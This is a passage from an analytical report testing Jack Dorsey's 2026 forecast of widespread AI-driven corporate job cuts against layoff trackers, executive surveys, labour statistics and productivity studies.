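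The middle reading, which accepts a cut of any size, requires cuts at 251 or more companies in the S&P 500, a majority of the index. The figure of 300 companies doesn't show that this has nearly happened, because many companies that cite AI are start-ups or smaller listed companies outside the index. Companies in the index also tend to cut more than 480 jobs each, so the same number of job cuts would involve fewer companies.

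A wider definition of "large companies" makes the forecast look worse. The United States has a little over 20,000 firms with 500 or more employees, so even 1,400 companies of that size would be only about 7 percent of the total.

All these estimates are biased slightly in favor of Dorsey's prediction. They include the 12,304 cuts from January and February, most of which either came before his letter or were Block's own. They would also count a company twice if it announced two rounds of cuts.

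### Why other trackers give different totals

Several other organisations count layoffs, mostly in technology. Their totals for 2025 ranged from about 123,000 to 246,000.

| Tracker | Technology cuts in 2025 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Layoffs.fyi | About 123,000 | Technology companies worldwide, from press reports and tips |
| Challenger | About 154,000 | Announcements by US-based technology employers |
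| RationalFX | About 245,000 | Technology companies worldwide, from official notices, the press and other trackers |
| TrueUp | About 246,000 | Technology companies worldwide, broadly defined |

The gap exists partly because the trackers define "technology company" differently. Amazon runs both data centres and warehouses, so a tracker can count all its layoffs, only those of office staff, or none. The trackers also treat uncertain numbers differently. If a company says it will close a department but not how many people work there, one tracker may leave the number blank and another may estimate it.

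RationalFX, a currency broker, and TrueUp, a technology job site, reported almost the same total, but this is weak confirmation because RationalFX uses TrueUp as one of its sources. By early March 2026, RationalFX had attributed about a fifth of the year's technology layoffs to AI and automation. Block's 4,000 cuts were a large part of that fifth.

The trackers have continued to differ in 2026. The TradingPlatforms report that IANS covered in August put technology layoffs worldwide at about 163,000 since January. Challenger had counted 149,023 by the end of July for US-based employers alone. The rest of the world is unlikely to have accounted for only the difference of about 14,000, so the worldwide count probably missed many layoffs or used a narrower definition of technology.

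People have bet on prediction markets about whether technology layoffs would be higher in 2026 than in 2025. Challenger counted 178,450 by the end of November 2026, already more than the roughly 154,000 it counted in all of 2025. But each market pays out according to the data source named in its rules, and trackers' counts differ so much that the choice of source could decide the bet. The result would also be weak evidence about Dorsey's forecast, because the bets are on the number of jobs cut, while he predicted how many companies would make cuts.

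### Cuts that no one announces

All these counts miss companies that shrink without announcing layoffs, either by not filling vacancies, as Klarna did, or by dismissing people in groups too small to require a legal notice. If many companies are doing this because of AI, Dorsey's prediction may be closer to right than it appears from the counts, at least on the loose reading.

If Challenger's figure captures only one in ten of the jobs that companies have cut because of AI, the true number would be about 1.4 million. At 100 jobs per company, that would be 14,000 companies, or a quarter of one percent of employer firms, which is still far from a majority. An undercount could matter more among the few hundred largest companies, but quiet reductions there are usually slow and would rarely match the two-fifths of its workforce that Block cut.

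Challenger's count is also limited to US-based employers, so it should leave out the plans of Barclays, Standard Chartered and British American Tobacco, except for any cuts their American subsidiaries announce. But it can include foreign jobs at American companies. P&G's plan covers its factories around the world, and Challenger may have assigned most of the cuts to Ohio because it lists some cuts by the location of the company's headquarters.

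### Whether the stated reason is true

Challenger records what employers say and does not check whether AI could do the dismissed workers' jobs. Andy Challenger has said that citing AI "can win over investors" but can also drive away employees and job applicants, so companies have reasons both to exaggerate its role and to hide it. He expects them to word their announcements more carefully as governments begin to regulate AI, which would make the count less informative.

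He said of the April figures that, whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, it was replacing "the money for those roles" (CBS News, 2026). By that standard, the AI total should include job cuts made to pay for data centres as well as those made because software has taken over the work. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market analytics firm Lightcast, said she did not see AI replacing workers en masse in the labour data, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026).

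New York State requires private companies with at least 50 full-time employees in the state to give 90 days' notice of large layoffs. In March 2025 it added a checkbox to the notice form for employers to indicate whether "technological innovation or automation" was a reason for the cuts, with a follow-up question about which technology, such as AI. By early 2026 about 160 companies, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, had filed notices on the new form, and none had ticked the box.

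Over roughly the same period, Challenger attributed tens of thousands of cuts across the country to AI. The counts differ partly because Amazon's New York layoffs were only a small part of its total, and because an executive who mentions AI to investors may not consider it the cause of a particular layoff. Companies may also be more careful on an official form than in a press release. An employer that ticks the box invites questions from the state, unions and the press, and gains nothing by it. The empty boxes suggest that many employers will credit AI for a layoff only when doing so helps them. They don't prove that nobody in New York lost a job to AI.

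## Surveys of executives and managers

Dorsey's forecast was about a majority of companies, and surveys, unlike layoff trackers, can estimate the share of companies that have cut jobs. They can also reach companies that shrink without announcing cuts. The results depend heavily on whether the question is about the past or the future. In the most careful surveys, fewer than one company in ten had cut jobs because of AI by early 2026, while in another survey 99 percent of chief executives expected AI to reduce headcount within two years.

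### What companies say AI has already done

*90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity* (Tangermann, August 2026) reported that more than 90 percent of executives had seen no effect of AI on employment at their own firms. The article appeared six months after Dorsey's letter, but its data predate the letter. They come from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), the survey of nearly 6,000 executives that Angelo mentioned when Block announced its cuts.

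The researchers worked with the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Macquarie University in Australia. Between November 2025 and January 2026, they asked executives in the four countries, mostly chief executives and finance chiefs, how AI had "affected the number of employees in your business over the past three years". The possible answers ranged from a rise of more than 5 percent to a fall of more than 5 percent. In Germany 95 percent chose "no effect", in the United States and Britain 89 percent, and in Australia 81 percent. Some of the rest said AI had added jobs. In the United States, the average reported effect was a 0.09 percent fall in employment.

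These percentages give more weight to companies with more employees, except in Australia, so small businesses don't explain why the figure is above 90 percent. That makes the survey a good guide to larger companies, the fairest group for testing Dorsey's forecast. But it only shows where they stood at the start of the one-year period he predicted, when very few had made cuts like those Block was about to make.

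The US Census Bureau surveyed a much broader group, sampling about 1.2 million businesses of every size. Some 117,000 answered its extra questions on AI between November 2025 and February 2026, a response rate of around 10 percent. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* and found that AI had reduced employment at only 2 percent of firms. That would be about 120,000 of six million employers if the figure covers all of them, and fewer if it covers only those using AI.

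One of their results supports Dorsey's argument. Companies that used AI in more departments and invested more in it were more likely to have cut jobs. Once the researchers accounted for this, individual workers' use of AI for their tasks made no significant difference. In March, Dorsey and Botha similarly distinguished rebuilding a company around AI from giving everyone a copilot. The result is only a correlation, and companies planning to cut costs may also buy the most software.

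The U.S. Census Bureau continued to survey businesses about AI use after Dorsey's letter. Between December 2025 and early May 2026, the share using AI stayed between 17 and 20 percent, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). About four-fifths of American businesses were therefore not using AI that spring and could hardly have reorganised around it as Dorsey predicted.

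Surveys about job cuts since February are less rigorous. In the consultancy McKinsey's 2026 annual AI survey, 14 percent of respondents said AI had shrunk their workforce and two-thirds reported little or no change, according to *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026). In July, ResumeTemplates (2026), a website for job seekers, polled 1,000 American managers at companies with more than 500 employees. Forty-four percent said their company had asked them to assess whether AI could replace a role. Three-quarters of that group decided that it could, but only 30 percent of the group, or 13 percent of all the managers polled, had replaced someone's job with AI.

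About a third of the managers polled had concluded that AI could do a job, but fewer than half of that third had acted on that conclusion. The poll included only managers who already used AI at work, so the share among all managers is probably lower.

Laid-off workers mention AI even less often. Gallup (2026) asked Americans who were out of work because of a layoff to describe the main cause in their own words, and 1 percent named AI. But employers don't always tell workers the real reason, and the survey covers only the first quarter of 2026.

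### What executives forecast

The executives in the four-country survey expected AI to have a much larger effect over the following three years than it had so far. About 26 percent thought it would reduce their own workforce, 63 percent expected no effect, and the remaining 11 percent or so expected to employ more people. On average, they predicted that their workforce would fall by 0.7 percent, or by 1.2 percent in the United States. Yotzov and colleagues estimated that this would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries by 2028.

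Only 8 percent of executives expected AI to cut their staff by more than 5 percent over the next three years. This was the largest cut they could choose, so an executive expecting to lose 6 percent of staff would have given the same answer as one expecting to lose 40 percent. But at most 8 percent could have been planning a cut like Block's, even over three years.

The researchers asked some of the British executives who foresaw a smaller workforce how it would shrink. They expected about two-thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people rather than layoffs, which is closer to the banks' plans than to Dorsey's single deep cut.

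American finance chiefs gave similar forecasts. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 senior financial executives between November 2025 and January 2026 for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. Most belonged to the panel of the CFO Survey, which Duke University runs with the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta. Asked which roles AI would replace, 44 percent named some, 50 percent said none and 6 percent were unsure.

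Fortune (2026) went beyond what the 44 percent said when it described them as planning AI-related job cuts, because a company can give a role to software and move the person who held it to another job. The companies that named such roles expected AI to reduce their total staff by an average of 0.55 percent in 2026. That would be 55 jobs at a company with 10,000 people, the size of Block before it cut 4,000.

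Baslandze and colleagues estimate that AI would lower employment across the whole economy by about 0.4 percent, or 502,000 jobs, in 2026. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 78,000 to 925,000. The central figure is about three and a half times the 142,393 AI job cuts that Challenger counted by the end of November, so if it is right, most of the reduction happens without an announcement. But it is only about half the million jobs that would be lost if 250 companies each cut 4,000.

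### Mercer's 99 percent

The most quoted forecast comes from Mercer, a consultancy that advises employers on pay, benefits and how to organise their staff. In its survey, 99 percent of chief executives expected AI to reduce headcount within two years. Mercer surveyed them in September and October 2025 and released the results on 25 February 2026, according to its *Investors say companies combining human and AI capabilities gain a competitive advantage* (2026). Dorsey's letter came out the next day, so the chief executives were not reacting to Block.

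Nearly 12,000 people took part in the survey, but most were employees, investors or human resources managers. IBTimes UK's *99% of CEOs Expect AI Layoffs by 2028* (2026) reports that 825 were top executives, only some of whom were chief executives.

The 99% of chief executives who expected AI to reduce their workforce within two years were agreeing to "at least some headcount reduction", according to Marsh's *Global Talent Trends 2026* (2026), the full report from Mercer's parent company. That wording includes very small reductions. A chief executive could agree while expecting to lose only ten jobs out of 50,000, or while planning only to leave vacancies open. Gizmodo's *99% of CEOs Expect AI-Driven Layoffs in the Next Two Years* described these reductions as layoffs. Two years from the fieldwork is also autumn 2027, more than six months after Dorsey's deadline.

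Other answers in the same survey suggest that executives expected milder changes than Block's cut. Almost two-thirds expected to retrain or redeploy between 11 and 30 percent of their workforce because of AI, and more than half named a shortage of talent as the main influence on their staffing plans. Ninety-eight percent planned to change their organisation's design. These plans resemble the structural change Dorsey predicted, though large companies reorganise so often that a survey in almost any year might have found something similar.

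A second survey of chief executives had less dramatic results. The consultancy Oliver Wyman, which belongs to the same group as Mercer, and the New York Stock Exchange surveyed 415 of them and published the findings in April. *Two CEO Surveys Confirm Near-Unanimous Expectation of AI-Driven Layoffs* (2026), a Machine Herald article written by an AI model, reports that 45 percent planned to keep headcount flat and that the share planning to reduce junior roles had risen from 17 to 43 percent in a year. The two surveys could both be right, because a company can cut junior jobs with AI and hire elsewhere, but keeping headcount flat would not produce the "significantly smaller team" Dorsey described.

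### The November poll of managers

In November 2026, ResumeTemplates found that 56 percent of 1,000 American managers at companies with more than 100 employees expected their employers to cut staff in the first half of 2027. Of the 1,000, 21 percent called cuts definite and 35 percent called them probable, according to EconoTimes' *Survey* (2026).

The 56 percent covers layoffs for any reason. Managers could give several reasons for the expected cuts, and more chose weak sales or a downturn (43 percent) than AI or automation (41 percent). If only those who expected cuts answered that question, about 23 percent of all the managers expected cuts at least partly because of AI. About 6 percent expected their company to lose more than a quarter of its staff, again for any reason. Many of the cuts would come too late to count toward Dorsey's prediction, because his one-year window ends less than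 two months into the period the poll asked about.

Results like this are also normal for the pollster. In January 2025, 45 percent of managers told ResumeTemplates (2025) that their companies would definitely or probably lay people off that year. Companies with hundreds of employees often dismiss a few people in a year, so the share of managers expecting layoffs will easily reach about half when a poll counts cuts of any size.

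ResumeTemplates uses Pollfish, an online service that finds respondents through the apps on their phones. Respondents don't have to prove that they are managers or that they know their employers' plans. Yotzov and colleagues warn that in paid online surveys of hard-to-find groups such as senior executives, impostors can make up as many as 80 percent of respondents. In the American and British parts of their own survey, staff recruited executives by telephone, confirmed who they were and did not pay them. These panels' past forecasts of sales and employment have also been fairly accurate. The November poll could still be right, but its thousand unverified answers deserve much less weight than the panels' answers.

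A survey's sample can also skew its results towards layoffs. LHH, a company that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, found that 69 percent of 600 American business and human resources leaders expected layoffs within a year (LHH's *Nearly 7 in 10 U.S. Leaders Anticipate Layoffs in the Next Year* (2026)). All 600 worked for organisations that already offer severance and help with job searches. Employers that never lay anyone off have little reason to offer either, so the sample left out many of the companies least likely to expect layoffs.

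### Why expected cuts exceed reported ones

Some of the gap is due to timing, since an executive can truthfully report that AI has not changed the workforce in the past three years and still expect it to shrink the workforce in the next three. AI also improved quickly over this period, and British executives had already become more pessimistic about jobs before Dorsey wrote. In early 2025 they expected AI to reduce their staff by 0.8 percent over three years, and by the following winter that had risen to 1.4 percent.

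But executives also seem to expect cuts sooner than they make them. In McKinsey's previous survey, about a year before the 2026 one, 32 percent of respondents thought AI would shrink their workforce within 12 months. In the 2026 survey, 14 percent said it had. The comparison is inexact because different people may have answered each time, but it covers much of the year in Dorsey's forecast. Companies have lately been much better at predicting whether they will use AI at all. In late 2025, just over 20 percent expected to be using it within six months, and about 21 percent were, according to TechInformed (2026), which draws on a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis.

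Survey results also depend on company size. The Census Bureau's usual figures count every company equally, while the Atlanta Fed's give large companies far more weight. This partly explains why a comparison by the Federal Reserve (2026) found that AI use at the end of 2025 was 18 percent in the Census Bureau's survey and 78 percent in the Atlanta Fed's. In the CFO Survey, companies with at least 500 employees expected AI to reduce their staff by 0.7 percent in 2026, while smaller ones expected slight growth. Mercer's chief executives probably run larger companies than the average American employer, so they would expect more cuts even if respondents to every survey were equally candid.

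The wording of the questions probably helps explain why 99 percent of Mercer's chief executives foresaw a reduction in jobs and only 26 percent of the executives in the central banks' survey did. An executive who expected to lose a handful of jobs would naturally choose "no effect" from the central banks' list of percentage ranges, but would have to say yes to Mercer's "at least some" reduction. Company size can't explain the gap, since the central banks' survey also gives large companies more weight.

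Executives also have reasons to sound ready for AI. In Mercer's survey, 72 percent of investors agreed that companies combining people and AI would gain a competitive advantage. A chief executive who has promised the board savings from AI is also unlikely to tell a pollster that there won't be any. In December 2025 the job-search site Resume.org polled 1,000 American hiring managers, and 59 percent said their companies presented layoffs or hiring slowdowns as AI-driven because it "plays better with stakeholders" than admitting to money problems, HR Dive reported. Only 9 percent said AI had fully replaced any roles, according to *The Great Turnover* (2026), Resume.org's own account of the poll. This was another online poll of unverified managers, so the exact percentages are doubtful.

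### Regret and rehiring

AI job cuts would not be structural changes if companies later hired the people back. Gartner, a research and advisory firm, predicts that by 2029 companies will rehire 30 percent of the employees they laid off because of AI, at much higher cost (Woollacott, 2026, *Replacing workers with AI?*). Because this is a forecast, it can't yet be weighed against actual cases such as Commonwealth Bank. Even if Gartner is right, most of the cuts would last, since 70 percent of the employees would not be rehired.

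### No majority except in Mercer's survey

| Survey | When | Result | What it means for the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yotzov and colleagues, past three years | November 2025 to January 2026 | Over 90% report no effect on jobs | All three readings started far from a majority |
| Bonney and colleagues | November 2025 to February 2026 | AI reduced jobs at 2% of firms | Against the strict and middle readings at the start |
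| Yotzov and colleagues, next three years | November 2025 to January 2026 | 26% expect fewer staff, 8% a cut of over 5% | Against all three |
| Baslandze and colleagues | November 2025 to January 2026 | 44% expect AI to replace some roles | Just short of the loose reading |
| Mercer | September to October 2025 | 99% of chief executives expect some reduction | For the loose reading |
| McKinsey, in Rike and Buchanan | 2026 | 14% say AI shrank their workforce | Against the strict and middle readings |
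| ResumeTemplates | July 2026 | 13% of managers replaced a job with AI | Against the strict and middle readings |
| ResumeTemplates, in EconoTimes | November 2026 | 56% expect cuts, about 23% partly because of AI | Against the strict and middle readings |

Only one of these surveys found majority support for Dorsey's prediction, and only for the loose reading. That survey's question was the easiest to agree with. Mercer's result is also weaker support than it looks, because a chief executive may expect some reduction by late 2027 without having concluded that the company can run with fewer people now.

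Executives answered the best of these surveys before Block's cuts and before the release of most of the AI models that companies were using by the end of 2026, so many may have changed their minds since. Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat their questions twice a year. If well over half of the executives in a new round expected AI to shrink their workforce, up from 26 percent, that would be much better evidence for the loose reading than Mercer's 99 percent.

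## Employment statistics and productivity studies

Surveys depend on what executives report or predict. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics instead estimates each month how many people have jobs and how many have lost one. Its figures include unannounced layoffs and don't depend on the reason an employer gives. They can't show how many companies made cuts or whether AI was the cause, but widespread layoffs as deep as Block's would be visible in them.

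### If half the private sector copied Block

Private employers in the United States had about 135 million people on their payrolls in February 2026, when Dorsey made his prediction. If companies employing half of those people cut 40 percent of their staff within a year, as Block did, they would lay off about 27 million people.

Layoffs are common even in ordinary years. Employers, including governments, laid off or dismissed 21.2 million people in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026). That is almost 1.8 million a month, or 1.1 percent of all jobs. The Block-sized cuts would add 27 million over a year, or 2.25 million a month, and more than double the monthly rate to about 2.5 percent. The country lost about 22 million jobs in March and April 2020, at the start of the pandemic. If none of the 27 million found new work, about a fifth of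 the labour force would be unemployed.

Cuts at a majority of the S&P 500 would be smaller but probably still visible. If 250 large companies had an average of 40,000 American employees each, cutting 40 percent of those jobs within a year would mean 4 million layoffs, or about 330,000 a month. Monthly layoffs ranged from 1.6 million to 1.9 million in 2025, so the extra cuts would raise a typical month to about 2.1 million, more than in any month that year.

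Smaller cuts could easily go unnoticed in the official figures. If each of the 250 companies cut only 4,000 jobs over a year, layoffs would rise by about 83,000 a month, well within the normal variation. The figures are therefore a good test of the strict reading of Dorsey's forecast but a poor test of the middle reading, under which a cut of any size counts.

### Layoffs and payrolls since February

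The wave of AI job cuts that Dorsey predicted has not appeared. Employers laid off or dismissed 1.6 million people in January and 1.7 million in July, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Irwin (2026) reports in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* that the layoff rate in October was 1 percent, near its historic low. At that rate, employers would have laid off roughly 18 million people in the first 11 months of the year. Challenger counted 142,393 AI-attributed cuts in those months, less than 1 percent of that number. Lightcast economist Elena Magrini likewise told Human Resources Director that AI was not replacing workers en masse.

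US payrolls fell by 6,000 in November, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, and the unemployment rate fell to 4.0 percent, according to the latest jobs report, released on 4 December (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) suggests that high interest rates and inflation were making employers cautious. Restaurants, hotels and other leisure businesses lost 31,000 jobs and governments lost 12,000. Neither group has featured much in announcements about AI.

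A fall of 6,000 is also well below the monthly change of about 122,000 needed for statistical significance, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). The direction is clearer over a longer period. Even after the latest downward revisions, payrolls in November were about 770,000 higher than in February, and unemployment had fallen from 4.4 percent.

The unemployment rate can fall because people stop looking for work. Rainey notes that this happened in November, when the labour force shrank by 178,000, and that it had shrunk by 1 million over the year. But nearly all of the yearly drop came between December and January, before Dorsey's letter, and the Bureau's annual update to its population estimates can shift the January figures. The labour force was about the same size in November as in February, so the fall in unemployment since February mostly reflects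 more people in work.

Employment fell in two of the three industries where AI cuts should appear first. The table compares each industry's change in employment from February to October with the full-year change that would result if companies with half of the industry's jobs cut 40 percent of their staff. The October figures are preliminary.

| Industry | February 2026 | October 2026 | Change | Change in a year if half the jobs were at companies that copied Block |
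|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 2.79 million | 2.73 million | −58,000 (−2.1%) | −560,000 |
| Financial activities | 9.15 million | 9.09 million | −64,000 (−0.7%) | −1.8 million |
| Professional and business services | 22.41 million | 22.60 million | +192,000 (+0.9%) | −4.5 million |
| All private employers | 135.1 million | 136.0 million | +846,000 (+0.6%) | −27 million |

The "information" sector covers software publishers, phone companies, film studios, broadcasters and newspapers. It lost about 6,500 jobs a month in the 13 months before Dorsey's letter and has lost about 7,300 a month since, so its decline has barely sped up. Job losses in financial activities, which include banks, insurers and property firms, have increased more, from about 3,000 a month to about 8,000. Hiring freezes at some banks that were bringing in AI may partly explain the increase, though high interest rates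 can also hurt lenders and estate agents. Even at the faster pace, financial activities would lose only about 1 percent of their jobs in a year.

Professional and business services, which grew, include law firms, consultancies and companies that write software for clients. AI should be able to do much of this work. Irwin points out that job openings in the sector rose by 108,000 in October, and those in finance and insurance rose by 162,000. But a one-month jump in openings is a poor predictor of job growth. Openings in finance and insurance rose by even more in January, yet employment in financial activities fell over the following months.

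Deep cuts in a few places may not show up in national totals. Private education and health services, which are mostly hospitals, clinics and care providers, account for over 40 percent of the private jobs added since February, and their growth could offset heavy losses elsewhere. Industry figures have the same weakness, since a bank that halves its call centre may also be hiring engineers. The 4,000 jobs Block cut were about one in every 34,000 in the private sector, so dozens of companies could have copied Block without noticeably changing the totals, but similar cuts at several hundred large companies would have been visible.

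The figures also lag behind companies' decisions. The Bureau counts anyone who received pay during the pay period that includes the 12th of the month, so people working out their notice still count as employed. Procter & Gamble's plan to cut jobs by 2030 will hardly affect the data before Dorsey's deadline. The Bureau also revises each month's payroll figure twice and later corrects the series against nearly complete tax records for March. The next correction will use March 2026, only weeks after Dorsey's letter. If the usual schedule holds, the correction covering the rest of his year won't come until early 2028.

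### Fewer jobs for young people

The best evidence that AI is already affecting employment concerns people at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, the firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do.

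Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the three least exposed groups, it rose by about 10 percent. Employment in the most exposed groups was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the least exposed groups, up from a 15 percent shortfall in July 2025. Experienced workers in exposed occupations had no comparable gap.

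Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no evidence of widespread job losses. Employment at the firms in their sample rose by about 6 percent over the period, and by about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. The sample leaves out firms that closed, so it overstates growth. It also has a relatively high share of large firms, which makes it more relevant to Dorsey's prediction because he was probably thinking of large companies.

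The losses among young workers are small compared with Block's cut of 40 percent of its staff in a few months. People aged 22 to 25 were less than a tenth of the sample, and slightly more than half of them had jobs exposed to AI at the start. An 11 percent fall in that group comes to at most about 0.6 percent of the firms' total workforce over three and a half years.

Block cut existing staff, but these firms hired fewer young people for exposed jobs and did not dismiss more of them. The rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell after 2022, by at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study by Hyman and others that found signs of higher layoff rates among college-educated Californians in exposed jobs.

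It is unclear whether AI caused the gap. The Stanford researchers found that young workers' employment fell about 18 percentage points further in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation halved that difference to 9 points. Graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, but if AI is best at the work graduates do, the adjustment also removes part of AI's effect. Employment in exposed and unexposed occupations had also diverged during the pandemic, before ChatGPT was released.

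Some evidence points to AI. The gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, so higher borrowing costs are unlikely to explain all of it. The losses were also concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to AI. Young workers' employment did not show the same decline in occupations where people mostly use AI to help with their own work.

Studies elsewhere have had mixed results. SIEPR, a Stanford institute for economic policy research, says other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, published by the Banque de France in October 2026, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. A Statistics Canada study, covered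 by Head Topics in November, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Young Canadians were also getting fewer jobs in occupations with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something other than AI was at least partly responsible for the decline.

Companies can adjust to AI by hiring more slowly, and the effect on employment can add up. About 62.8 million Americans left or lost a job in 2025, and employers hired 63.0 million. If employers had replaced only 95 of every 100 workers who left or lost a job, employment would have fallen by about 3 million in a year without any extra layoffs. Slower hiring mainly harms people trying to get into work, such as graduates, and very little of that harm appears in the layoff rate. Rainey reports that Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, describes the United States as stuck in a "low hire, low fire"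 situation.

But slower hiring is weak support for Dorsey's forecast. As at the banks, it shrinks a company over several years, while Dorsey predicted cuts within one year. It also removes managers only if they happen to leave.

### Twice the code per developer

Block's evidence that a smaller team can do more with AI comes from Block itself, but academics have studied another software company in much greater detail. In June 2025, that company's chief technology officer told each engineer to double the number of pull requests they completed within 12 months. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which colleagues usually review before it is added. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

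The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers checked whether developers had simply split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target, but the median pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain in pull requests per developer.

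AI accounted for only part of the doubling. To isolate its effect, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use the tools with the change among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same that month. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46 percent. Two other methods gave increases of only about 14 and 18 percent, and the 18 percent figure was not statistically significant. The researchers think those methods understate an effect that grows as people use the tools more.

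A team that loses 40 percent of its people needs those who remain to produce 1.67 times as much to maintain its output. If they produced 1.46 times as much, the team would complete about 12 percent fewer pull requests than before. By this measure, a company could cut slightly under a third of its developers and maintain its output, but not increase it. The figures are more favorable to Dorsey over time, because developers who had used AI for nine months were producing about twice as much as before, and the models have improved since April.

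Other companies may gain less. The company studied put no limit on employees' use of AI tools, and the researchers regard its results as closer to an upper bound than an average. The gain was 44 percent in code repositories started since 2022 but only about 12 percent in older ones, where it was not statistically significant. Banks that run on decades-old programs may therefore see smaller gains. Cost is less of an obstacle. Spending on the main tool, Claude Code, reached $856 per developer in April, a rate of about $10,000 a year, which is little compared with an engineer's salary.

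One result supports Dorsey and Botha's plan to replace managers with player-coaches. Managers' output rose by about 86 percent when they took up AI, more than any other group's. A large percentage gain was easier for them because they had written little code before, but AI seems to make it more practical to lead people and still write code.

The extra code also had to be checked. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share reviewed by a human fell from 89 to 68 percent, while AI reviewed a growing share. The company did not later reverse a larger share of changes, so quality did not obviously collapse. But some defects take longer to find, and fewer people knew what was in the code. The study did not measure how useful the added code was to customers.

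### From code to finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied whether more code leads to more products. They found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases, the versions that users receive, by only 30 percent, MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads did not rise to match.

The gap makes sense if writing code is only part of the job. Suppose a release takes 100 hours, with 36 spent writing code and 64 spent deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and talking to customers. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast (a 180 percent increase), the 36 hours shrink to 13. The release then takes 77 hours, so the same team can make 30 percent more of them. Further increases in coding speed would help less and less, because the other 64 hours would remain. AI may also speed up those other tasks, but showing that teams can be smaller would then require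 evidence about those tasks as well.

A company in that position could make as many releases as before with 23 percent fewer hours of work. That saving is substantial, but it is a little over half the size of Block's cut and applies only to the people who make software. The company could also keep everyone and release more. Its choice depends largely on whether customers will pay for the extra software, as Cannon-Brookes argued at Atlassian before it cut jobs.

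The company that He and colleagues studied seems to have chosen to build more. Its total pull requests rose to 3.1 times the earlier level, while pull requests per developer doubled. The number of people submitting code must therefore have grown too, by nearly half on a rough calculation. Some of the additional contributors may have been managers and other existing staff who had rarely submitted code before.

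## Why companies might copy the cuts, and the charge of AI washing

A company whose engineers work faster can build more or employ fewer people. Its choice depends on investors, rivals and ordinary cost pressure as well as the quality of its AI tools. The motive for cutting jobs matters to Dorsey's forecast because some motives could spread across most large companies within a year, while others would affect only companies where software can already do much of the work.

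### Cuts that follow what AI can do

If Dorsey is right that smaller teams with AI do more, layoffs should come first in coding and customer support, where the tools work best, and spread to other jobs as the tools improve. Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs told Axios that AI explanations for layoffs are most credible at large technology companies, which use AI heavily and have more jobs exposed to it. But those companies make up less than half of the S&P 500. Cuts that depend on AI's abilities could reach a majority (251 companies) by February 2027 only if the tools became good enough at insurance, retail and factory work, and companies in those industries reorganised around them.

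This explanation also implies that the heaviest users of AI should be shrinking, but the evidence conflicts. Bonney and colleagues found that firms using AI in more departments were more likely to have cut jobs. The Jerusalem Post's *The dirty trick behind the massive tech layoffs* reports that companies that adopted AI intensively increased their workforce by 10 percent. Neither result shows AI's effect on employment, because a growing company can afford more software and also needs more people.

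### How investors reacted

Block's shares closed at $54.53 on 26 February and rose to nearly $69 in after-hours trading (Kurtenbach, 2026, *Jack Dorsey lays off 40% of Block*). They were still up more than 20 percent before the market opened the next morning. The quarterly results Block published with the layoff announcement were too ordinary to explain such a jump. Adjusted earnings were 65 cents a share, one cent more than analysts expected, and revenue fell slightly short (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Block rallies after Dorsey slashes 40% of workforce in AI-native reset*). Investors were reacting mainly to the layoffs and to a higher profit forecast that probably reflected them.

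Investors could have bought Block's shares because they thought the company had been overstaffed, even if they didn't believe Dorsey about AI. Block had roughly 600 million shares, so a 20 percent rise added about $6.5 billion to its market value. That is roughly seven to eight times what the company expects to save each year, a price an investor could have paid for the smaller payroll alone.

Other chief executives may have noticed the jump, especially those whose shares were doing badly. Block's shares had lagged while it restructured from 2024, according to Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026). In *המשקיעים דורשים את ליטרת הבשר שלהם* ("Investors demand their pound of flesh"), an Israeli commentary on monday.com's July layoffs, שחף (2026) asks whether the cuts would persuade shareholders to give the company more time.

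But Block's reward was unusual. In 2025, Goldman Sachs analysts found that shares fell by an average of 2 percent after companies announced layoffs and gave harmless-sounding reasons such as automation (Clifford, 2025, *Goldman Sachs expects layoffs to keep rising*). Investors had previously tended to welcome layoffs that were part of a strategic restructuring.

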